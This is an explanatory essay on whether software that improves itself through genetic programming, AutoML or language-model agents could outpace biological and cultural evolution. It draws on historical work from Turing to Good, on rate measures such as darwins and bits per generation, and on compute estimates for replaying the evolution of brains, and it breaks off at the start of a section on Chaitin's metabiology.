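# The speed and limits of software that improves itself by genetic programming and automated machine learning

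## The claim that improved programs could outpace evolution and culture

Self-improving software produces better versions of itself, or of other programs, without a person writing each change. Computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s. In genetic programming, a computer searches for programs by repeatedly varying a population of them and selecting among the results. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a program searches for the settings, architectures or training algorithms of machine learning systems. In a newer approach, a language model proposes the changes. Language models learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text, so they can also write code.

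Some writers think that successive generations of automatically improved programs could advance faster than both biological evolution and human culture, meaning the knowledge and methods that people pass on by teaching, imitation and writing. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) made a clear early version of this comparison in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge wrote that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads first. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Vinge did not measure any of these speeds, and the prediction depends on many assumptions about what machines can do.

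### The basic terms

To improve a program automatically, a search procedure first makes altered copies of it, a step called variation. The alterations may be random, may combine pieces of two earlier programs, or may come from a language model that edits the code. An evaluator, called the fitness function in genetic programming, then scores each copy. If the aim is a program that sorts lists, the evaluator might run each copy on a hundred jumbled lists and count how many it puts in order. In the next step, selection, the procedure keeps the higher-scoring copies as the starting point for another round. Each round is called a generation.

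*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines two terms needed to describe the newer systems. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It observes the state of its task, chooses an action such as running some code, looks at the result, and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible, including its instructions, tools, memory and control code. Both people and the agent can read and edit the harness, which makes it the most concrete place for an agent to rewrite itself.

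### The argument in five premises

The claim rests on five premises, and each could fail separately.

1. Trials are cheap and fast: a computer can make and test a new version of a program in far less time than organisms take to reproduce or people take to work out and spread a new method.
2. Variation yields useful programs: improvements turn up among the altered copies often enough for a search to find them.
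3. Better programs become better improvers: a gain in what the programs can do also raises the quality or speed of the next round of improvement.
4. An automatic test can tell better from worse, without waiting for a person to judge.
5. Returns do not shrink faster than gains build up: as the easy improvements run out, the growing power of the process makes up for it.

Software would improve quickly for a while if trials took little compute, variation was useful and the test was reliable. The improvement would last only if the gains from further trials did not shrink much, and it would accelerate only if better programs were also better at improving programs. So someone can accept that software sometimes improves very quickly and still reject the claim that it could outpace evolution and culture.

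*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds a precedent for acceleration in both biology and technology, where existing core processes became the parts from which new, higher-level capabilities arose. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, instead expects improvement to slow in ordinary self-improving software, because the search finds the easy gains first and later ones are less frequent and less significant.

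The other premises also depend on conditions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with two alternatives. In the first, offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired. In the second, an agent also guides how variants are produced and selected. Each process adapts faster than the one before it, but only when learning is effective enough, which is close to assuming the second premise. Chen and colleagues found that the automatic test limits every kind of system in their survey. Self-improvement works best where a formal checker can verify the result, and worst where the only check is the model's own evaluation of its work.

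### Three things that people call self-improvement

A program can improve its own output. For example, a language model can reread its draft and correct a mistake, but the model itself is unchanged once the task is over.

In first-order improvement, a program gets better at its task while the process that improves it stays the same. For example, a genetic programming system might evolve a faster sorting routine but be no better at evolving routines afterwards. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, whose play improved within a fixed learning framework that people had designed.

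The claim about pace requires second-order improvement, in which a program improves whatever improves it. Small examples have existed for a long time. *Learning Timed Automata via Genetic Programming* (2018) describes searches in which every candidate carries a number that sets how drastically mutation will change it, and this number also mutates. Candidates with a good value tend to survive, so the search adjusts how strongly it mutates candidates as it runs. But it adjusts only that number, and the rest of the search stays as the programmer wrote it.

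A program that improves itself does not necessarily set off runaway improvement, either. Yampolskiy gives the example of applying an optimizer, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, to its own code. For illustration, the first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more the gain would be zero. The gains stop because the rewritten optimizer runs faster but still uses the same optimization methods, so it soon finds no further improvements.

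Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improved version carries out or shapes the next round of improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can involve a whole research arrangement of people, agents, evaluators and computers, not just one AI rewriting its own code, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Using more AI in the laboratory does not by itself meet that condition. This seems the right criterion, since researchers can measure whether the last round made the next one go better.

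### Turing, Friedberg and Good

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another.

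Turing saw this as a kind of evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponded to the hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than natural evolution, since "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages" and an intelligent experimenter could measure them sooner. The experimenter could also do better than random mutation, because if he could trace the cause of a weakness, he could probably think of a change to fix it.

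Both of these advantages come from the person guiding the search. Turing's argument gives a reason to think that guided search beats blind search, but it doesn't settle what happens when a machine has to do the guiding. Turing himself taught one child machine a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as a success. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, trace the idea of evolution on a computer to a report Turing wrote in 1948, which the director of his laboratory, a grandson of Charles Darwin, dismissed as a "schoolboy essay". By one count they cite, people arrived at the idea independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s.

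Richard Friedberg, a medical student who spent a summer at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, had a computer improve programs without human help. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, an IBM 704 simulated a very simple computer named Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". The learner filled Herman's memory with a program of 64 instructions, Herman ran it, and the teacher checked the answer. Friedberg summarised the method in 1958 as trying many programs and favouring, at each place in the program, the instruction most often associated with success. A typical problem was to compute the logical AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and store the result in a given location.

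The machine learned to solve a few extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than it would have taken a procedure that wrote programs at random and kept no record of earlier attempts.

The learner changed one instruction at a time, and such small steps could not take it from a bad program to a good one when every program in between was equally bad. It also gave credit to single instructions, although an instruction is useful only in combination with others. A follow-up paper, *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), changed the procedure and gave the machine some helpful instructions to start with, which brought its performance up to only slightly worse than chance. From runs with the scoring switched off, Friedberg and colleagues concluded that grading individual instructions can help. But the changes may merely have made the search take larger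 and more random steps, which would also move its performance towards chance. This explanation seems stronger, since a learning method should beat chance before anyone credits it with learning.

Splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order did work, and it used no reward mechanism. This mattered because difficulty multiplies when tasks are combined. By a simple probability argument, a task made of two of Friedberg's smallest tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long as one of them, perhaps a million hours of computing. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was as near his goal as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

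I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, added the premise about better improvers in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, of "type II", and improving this method is type II learning, "and so on". Good later concluded in the lecture that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

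In a famous 1965 argument, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. In 1966, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote that once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

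Good's argument rests mostly on his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. The argument doesn't apply to programs that sort lists or tune a neural network, which are good at one thing and may be no use for improving their successors. Nor does it show that each better design leads to another of equal worth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, challenged Good's use of "unquestionably" and compared the problem to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron releases more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it releases fewer. Turing had used the same comparison in 1950, when he asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical", so that one idea put into it would produce more than one in return. Neither Turing nor Yudkowsky claimed to know the equivalent average for machines.

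### What "outpace" could mean

Software already outpaces evolution and culture in the number of generations it gets through in a year, but Friedberg's machine shows that this proves little. Vinge himself raised the same doubt when he suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight.

How fast a program improves depends on both the size of the improvement in each generation and the number of generations in a year. Larger improvements are not enough if the generations take too long. If each generation multiplies a program's performance by 1 + *g* and there are *n* generations in a year, performance grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> over the year. A search that runs a thousand generations a year and gains 0.01% in each improves performance by about 10.5%. A team of engineers who release one new version a year,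 20% better than the last, improve their program more in the same time.

The claim worth testing is therefore about improvement per year on a task that matters, since a score can rise without anything useful happening. A machine can sometimes win by this measure through the sheer number of its attempts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) sets as its standard an AI that improves itself better than its human creators can improve it, and reports progress towards this in narrow settings, including the design of learning algorithms. Human researchers had better ideas, but the machine made up for this by trying far more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* doubts that more attempts are always enough, arguing that the great breaks in science do not come merely from moving faster within an existing framework.

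People have begun to compare the pace of software improvement directly with that of culture. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the pace at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Over the past year, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, and METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with the work. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the figure, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only people and programs working together, on benchmarks, at one company. Comparing software with biological evolution is harder because there is no common benchmark. A lizard's leg and a sorting program have no shared task, so we can compare only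 how fast each changes relative to where it started.

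## How fast biological and cultural evolution are

Researchers have measured the pace of evolution in two main ways. Biologists and archaeologists track how quickly a trait changes, such as the length of a leg or an arrowhead. Geneticists estimate how much information natural selection can add to a species each generation.

### Change measured in darwins

The usual unit for change in a trait is the darwin, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane defined. It measures proportional change, so the same unit works for a mouse, an elephant or a clay pot. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) per million years. If a trait averages *x*<sub>1</sub> at first and *x*<sub>2</sub> later, and Δ*t* is the time between the two measurements in millions of years, then:

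rate in darwins = |ln *x*<sub>2</sub> − ln *x*<sub>1</sub>| / Δ*t*

Suppose the average leg in a population of lizards grows from 20 to 21 millimetres in 50 years. The natural logarithm of 21/20 is about 0.0488, and 50 years is 0.00005 million years, so the rate is about 976 darwins. This rate describes change over a short period and shouldn't be projected far forward, because a million years at 976 darwins would multiply leg length by e^976, which is physically impossible.

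*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) measured cultural and biological evolution in the same unit, the darwin. Until then, the belief that culture evolves faster had rested mostly on anecdotes. The paper compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, taken from the archaeological literature, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The artefact measurements included the lengths of arrowheads and houses, the thickness of pots and window glass, and the diameter of clay pipe stems. The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187. The fastest artefacts, iron and steel projectile points from Saskatchewan, reached 614,969 darwins, about twice the fastest animal rate.

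These averages are misleading, because measured rates fall as the time between measurements gets longer. Perreault gives two reasons. Over a long period a trait may grow, shrink and grow again, so the net change is small. Bodies also have limits, so a leg can get only so long before it stops being useful, but the rate is still divided by the full time elapsed. Artefacts show the same pattern. Archaeologists usually measure recent changes over shorter intervals, which helps explain why recent culture seems to change faster than ancient culture.

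To get round this, Perreault fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two lines at the same interval. Multiplying a rate in darwins by the interval in millions of years, then raising *e* to the result, gives the factor by which a trait changed. For example, 349 darwins over a thousand years gives *e*<sup>0.349</sup>, or about 1.42, which is a 42% increase.

| Interval | Animal bodies | Artefacts |
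|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins (1%) | 76,104 darwins (1%) |
| One year | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6.3%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

The difference in accumulated change between artefacts and animals is small over a year, but it widens over longer intervals because change in animals levels off sooner. On the fitted lines, an interval a thousand times longer multiplies the accumulated change, measured on a logarithmic scale, by about 16 for artefacts and about 4 for animals.

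O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that most of the fall in biological rates as the interval lengthens comes from errors in the data, which inflate rates over short intervals. If two samples of an unchanged trait differ by 1% through error, the formula gives nearly 10,000 darwins over one year but only about 10 over a thousand years. When they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in five biological datasets, they got almost the same falling curve. In the largest dataset, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, and curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

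They did not test the artefacts, but an error of 1 or 2% would produce figures about as large as Perreault's one-year figures, which are therefore weak evidence. The thousand-year gap is much more reliable, because the same error would add only 10 or 20 darwins to either rate.

Long generations could also make animals appear to evolve slowly, so Perreault recalculated the rates as change per generation. He counted 20 years as a human generation and left out fossils because their generation times are not well known. Artefacts still changed faster than animals. Culture seems to let a long-lived species change at a pace otherwise possible only for short-lived ones.

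The artefact figures may even be too low over short periods. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in, so abrupt changes tend to be missing from the data. A bigger problem for any claim about improvement is that a thicker pot is not necessarily better, and darwins measure change in either direction, whether or not it helped anyone.

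### Pop songs and finches

Lambert, Leroi and colleagues found in *The Pace of Modern Culture* (2020) that several kinds of modern culture change no faster than many animal populations. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the share of articles on a given medical subject. They compared these traits with those in famous field studies of animals such as the scarlet tiger moth and Darwin's finches, the Galápagos birds whose beaks change visibly within decades.

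Much of the apparent conflict with Perreault comes from the choice of animals. Biologists had picked these species because they hoped to see them evolve within a human career, and Lambert and colleagues treat their rates as close to the upper limit for animals. Perreault's collection covers far more kinds of animal, many of which evolve slowly. His fitted lines imply that artefacts would change about three times as much as animals over fifty years, and deliberately choosing fast animals could easily offset a difference of that size.

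Another objection, from Perreault, is that the animals in the newer study breed about once a year. Perreault told Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the fair comparison is with a species that has a generation time like ours. Leroi accepts that even the slowest of the cultural products evolves faster than human biology, but defends the comparison on the grounds that a pop song also has a generation of about a year, the time other musicians take to write, record and release something it inspired.

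The result also depends on which products were studied. Fashions in music come and go, so a trait can change a lot from one year to the next and end the half-century near where it began. Leroi thinks the average stays in place because people like moderate novelty and producers cater to this. The study had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expects would "almost certainly" turn out to evolve very fast compared with living things. So the result shows that some parts of modern culture are conservative, but it has little bearing on the parts people usually have in mind when they call culture fast.

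Culture may not have a single typical pace, because some inventions change how quickly others arrive. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016) modelled this mathematically in *Game-Changing Innovations*. People in the model occasionally make a "lucky leap", a major invention that makes a set of related tools possible. They also lose tools by chance, so the number of tools eventually levels off. In one simulation of 20 people, it settled at around 480.

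A few rare inventions then raise that level. Better farming can feed more people, who have more ideas and forget fewer of them, and writing makes it harder to lose what earlier generations knew. In the simpler version of the model, the number of tools at the plateau grows with the square of the population, so a population 1.4 times larger can keep about twice as many. This is second-order improvement without a computer, since a product of culture improves the process that produces culture. The model doesn't show that history went this way, only that bursts of invention between long quiet periods can happen without an outside cause, such as a change in the climate or in the brain. A rate of cultural change measured from arrowheads may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a society that has printing presses.

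### Bits per generation

Measuring the rate of evolution in darwins requires a physical trait that can be measured, such as length. Geneticists can also work without such a trait, by measuring how much information selection puts into the genes.

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely the same genes would be to arise by chance. DNA uses four letters, so a random letter has a one in four chance of being right, and each right letter counts as 2 bits. Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, or a fifth of a bit per year.

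The number of offspring that die or fail to breed sets a rough limit on how much information selection can add per generation. Suppose each pair of parents has four offspring and the population stays the same size. Two of the four breed, so selection removes half. If half of the offspring carry a useful variant of some gene, and selection removes exactly those without it, then selection has picked one of two equally likely possibilities, which is one bit. If each pair has 16 offspring and two survive, selection can halve the possibilities three times, which is 3 bits. In general, a pair with *n* offspring allows at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/2) bits per generation. The real figure should be lower, since many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

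Robert Worden derived this limit in 1995 and restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He counts only information that shows in the body or behaviour of a species. A species gains one bit when it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to only blue, or when the spread of its body weights halves. The limit applies to the whole species and all its traits combined, so eyes, immunity and brains share the same few bits. Because the human brain grew rapidly for only about two million years, Worden concludes that only a few percent of its design can be new compared with the brains of other primates.

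The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. Without sex, mutation is the only source of variety, and the population gains about one bit per generation. With recombination, each child gets a mixture of both parents' genes, and the population gains about √*G* bits per generation.

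The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If a genome has 10,000 positions set at random, the average animal has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040, so one round of selection adds about 40 good positions. In a population of clones, the gains would soon stop because the survivors' descendants would be too alike for selection to work. Recombination restores the spread by reshuffling the good positions, so the next round adds about as many again. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain would be around 10,000 bits per generation instead of one.

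Worden replies that fitness does not add up in this way. A protein works because its whole chain folds into the right shape, so correcting its DNA letters one at a time, in any order, cannot steadily improve it. A series of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes. In an eye or a brain, one wrong connection can make many right ones useless. Worden also objects that MacKay counts "good" positions in the genome, which no biologist can observe, instead of traits.

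To show how slow evolution should be, Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits that each add 2%. At the start of a stage, one animal in 16 has the right combination by chance. With a 2% advantage, that combination takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation.

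But in this example the ten stages happen one after another, whereas recombination helps in MacKay's model because it lets selection work on many improvements at the same time. If each of the ten parts were useful alone, they could all spread in roughly the time it takes one to spread. So the disagreement is mostly about how often parts are useful alone, which varies from trait to trait and can't be calculated in advance with a formula.

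Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, found a more general limit. They compare the populations that selection would tend to produce with those that mutation and chance would produce alone, and measure the difference in bits. They prove that the gain in one generation is at most:

*k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the size of the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 where selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how much fitness varies. It is the sum, over all genotypes, of *w* log<sub>2</sub> *w* times the genotype's share of the population, where *w* is the genotype's fitness divided by the population average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, *C* is 0.5 × 2 × log<sub>2</sub> 2, or one bit.

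The older limits allowed only that one bit. The new limit multiplies it by the number of individuals, because selection influences the choice of parents separately for every individual born. A population gets near this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. In the special case that the earlier proofs described, selection is so strong that a new variant takes over in a single generation, and the population gains only one bit for each unit of *C*.

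For humans, with an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness (*C* of about 0.03), selection can add at most 600 bits of information per generation. At that rate, it could fill a tenth of the genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some would have reversed earlier gains.

They also ran a simulation that bears on Worden's objection. It had 1,000 genes, and each good variant multiplied an animal's fitness by 1.01 instead of adding to it. Weak selection still maintained about 88 bits, with a very low cost of selection. So evolution can work on many genes at once even when their effects on fitness multiply. The objection still holds where a single fault ruins everything, as is often the case in computer programs. Friedberg found this when changing one instruction at a time.

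### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Copying errors constantly damage genes, so a species needs some selection just to keep the genetic information it has. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) estimated how much information selection could maintain in a mammal. He started from the one-bit limit and an old principle in genetics that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A mild mutation kills a smaller share of its carriers than a severe one, but it spreads to more of them before it dies out, so the total number of deaths is the same. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. Yudkowsky concluded that one bit of selection could protect at most 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

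Yudkowsky then checked this with a simulation, which gave a different answer. An addendum withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but kept the more widely held view that evolution gains about one bit per generation. A later summary of the discussion on the forum LessWrong explains the mistake. Removing a mutation may take a death, but the same death can remove many others, because the animals that die tend to carry more than their share. If animals carry *M* harmful mutations on average, removing the worse half of the population lowers that average by about the square root of *M*. This is MacKay's effect again, but here it preserves information instead of adding it.

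Yudkowsky's remaining point is that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. This is a reasonable impression, but nobody has counted the bits in a real genome, and Hledík and colleagues say that doing so will require more work. One bit per generation is a fair rule of thumb for asexual populations and for strong selection. Sexual species with many genes of small effect could in principle gain bits hundreds of times faster, but how often they do is unknown.

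### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain and left them to evolve in flasks of sugar solution. Every day, someone in the laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold. That takes about 6.6 doublings, each of which is a generation, so the bacteria go through about 2,400 generations a year. By 2022 they had passed 75,000 generations. The same number of human generations, at 20 years each, would take 1.5 million years.

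The laboratory periodically freezes samples, which it can revive to test the evolved bacteria in direct competition with their ancestors. By 50,000 generations, the typical population grew about 70% faster than the original strain in these tests. Around two thirds of that gain came in the first 10,000 generations, and improvement then slowed greatly but did not stop. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no maximum, fitted the fitness data better than a curve that levels off. No experiment can prove that the gains will never end, but the bacteria showed no sign of reaching a maximum after tens of thousands of generations in the same conditions.

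A gain of 70% over 50,000 generations is about 0.001% per generation, but the generations are so short that this comes to around 2.5% per year. Larger changes occasionally happen. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The other populations had the same food and a similar number of generations but did not evolve this ability. Long runs of evolving programs have tended to stop improving sooner.

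### Using these measures on programs

Darwins are easy to calculate for a program. If its running time halves in a year, it changes at about 693,000 darwins, faster than anything in Perreault's collection. But a programmer can halve the running time in an afternoon by removing one inefficient loop. Programs also have no standard trait to measure, such as bone length in animals, so someone has to choose one and may choose the one that changed the most. A file that doubles in size in a year because it fills up with useless code also changes at 693,000 darwins.

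Short intervals distort measured rates even more for software than for animals. If a benchmark score goes up 5% by luck between two runs a day apart, the rate is nearly 18 million darwins. A comparison of software with evolution should at least use the same interval for both, but hardly any software has a record longer than a few decades.

Bits are better suited to programs, because they don't depend on measuring a physical trait. If a search keeps only the best of 1,024 candidates, the test has supplied at most 10 bits, however good it is. Hledík and colleagues point out that in genetic algorithms, a family of methods closely related to genetic programming, a larger population takes more computing, since the computer has to test every candidate. The most that a population can gain per generation rises in proportion to its size, so more computing can speed up progress. Harsher selection is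 a poor substitute for a larger population. Past a certain point, it speeds up progress in the first few generations but slows it in later ones, because it destroys variety that they would have used.

But the measure needs a baseline, which is what the population would look like without selection. This is fairly clear for genes, because mutation shuffles a genome of known size. Programs can grow or shrink from one generation to the next, but one can still run the search with the scoring switched off, as Friedberg did. The baseline is much harder to interpret when a language model edits the programs. The model was trained on code that people wrote, so a single edit may add thousands of bits that didn't come from the search's tests. Counting only the bits that selection adds makes such a search look far slower than it is, but counting all of them attributes decades of human programming to the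 search.

The number of bits also doesn't determine how long a search will take. Suppose a program needs 40 yes-or-no choices to be right. If the test gives credit for each correct choice, a search can try them one at a time and finish in about 40 trials. If the program does nothing until all 40 are right, blind search needs about a trillion. This is one reason some researchers have tried to estimate directly how much computing it would take to replay evolution.

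## How much search a complex program needs

The computer scientists Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou asked what algorithm could have created all of life in only a trillion steps. That is roughly the number of generations since life began about 3.5 billion years ago, an average of about one a day, because most of our ancestors were microbes. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes their remark that a phone's processor performs many more steps than that in an hour. If a computer could produce and test one generation per millisecond, a trillion generations in sequence would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

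The number of generations is therefore not the obstacle, but this calculation counts only one member of each generation. The researcher Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. At a millisecond each, a single processor would need about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> years to test 10<sup>30</sup> programs. A billion processors running in parallel would need about 30 billion years, roughly twice the age of the universe.

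A millisecond is also too short to test anything complicated. In that time a computer can check whether a short program sorts a list, but testing whether an artificial brain learns well requires giving it time to learn. If each test takes a minute, a trillion generations take 1.9 million years, even with enough processors to test the whole population at once. Yampolskiy argues that nobody has evolved non-trivial software from scratch because it requires too much computing. He adds that some tests may need people. It is hard to see how anyone could score an operating system without asking users to try it.

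### Replaying the evolution of brains

A search for intelligent software wouldn't have to repeat everything evolution did. For example, it wouldn't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore estimated how much computation it would take to replay only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They counted neurons instead of animals because testing a brain requires running it.

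Their middle case works like this:

1. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, the total is 10<sup>24</sup>. This is generous, since most insects have smaller brains. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, giving 10<sup>25</sup> neurons.
2. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of the neuron's life, so running all of them at natural speed takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations per second.
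3. Fitting a billion years into one year means running everything a billion times faster, which takes 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second, kept up for a year.

The answer depends heavily on how detailed the simulated neurons must be. A model that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million operations per second, and the most detailed models take thousands of times more. Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The inputs they list put the low end at about 10<sup>34</sup>, but the error hardly matters in a range this wide.

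Leaving out the chemistry saves a lot of computation. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, whom Yampolskiy quotes, estimated that all the DNA copying, RNA transcription and protein synthesis in the history of life took about 10<sup>50</sup> operations. The middle case for brains totals about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> operations over its year. The comparison is rough because an operation in a cell is not the same as an operation on a chip.

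When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer managed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Computing capacity has grown enormously since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported figures from the research group Epoch AI for more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction. Together they have the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had earlier put the total at more than 15 million, but its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

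One H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. All 44 million would perform about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. The middle case needs about a hundred trillion times that speed, and the real gap is somewhat larger, because chips rarely reach their rated speed and a simulation may need more precise numbers.

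Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate the gap would close in about 34 years. But much of this growth comes from buying more chips, and spending can't keep multiplying for decades when Epoch AI already puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

A more efficient search would probably have to close most of the gap. Much of evolution's search went toward things other than intelligence, such as the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste and could also set tests that get harder gradually. Tests in a simple artificial world might take far fewer operations than simulating a whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and had no good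 basis for choosing between these figures. A reduction of 14 orders would bring the middle case within today's capacity, so the estimate doesn't show whether a replay is feasible.

Language models are some evidence that a search can need far less computation. These models can write working programs, yet developers trained every existing one with a small part of the world's computing capacity, all of which would be a hundred trillion times too small for the middle case. However, the models learned from text that people wrote, so they started with much of the knowledge that evolution and culture had already produced. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how much computation a search from nothing would need.

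### Earth may have been lucky

The estimate also assumes that one replay would be enough. A simulation on the scale of Earth would probably succeed if intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. But even if it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the few civilisations that exist would still find that evolution had produced them, because nobody is around to notice the failures. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and it means that our own existence may tell us very little about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If one planet in a million succeeds, the search would need around a million attempts, which raises the middle case from 10<sup>37</sup> to about 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second.

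Some philosophers think we can infer more than this from our existence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories on which there are many observers. Someone who began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely should then think easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as hard evolution. That would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption.

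The main rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, has people reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. On this view, the fact that humans exist doesn't settle how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the biological record matters. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows nevertheless evolved memory and tool use separately from the human line, so those steps probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and no other species has reached human-level intelligence, so either evolving neurons or reaching human-level intelligence could have taken such luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

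### Chaitin's evolving software

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin asked what could be proved about programs that change at random, rather than estimating how much search evolution needed on Earth. He called this approach metabiology. An organism in his model is a program that calculates a single whole number and stops, and it is fitter if the number is larger.

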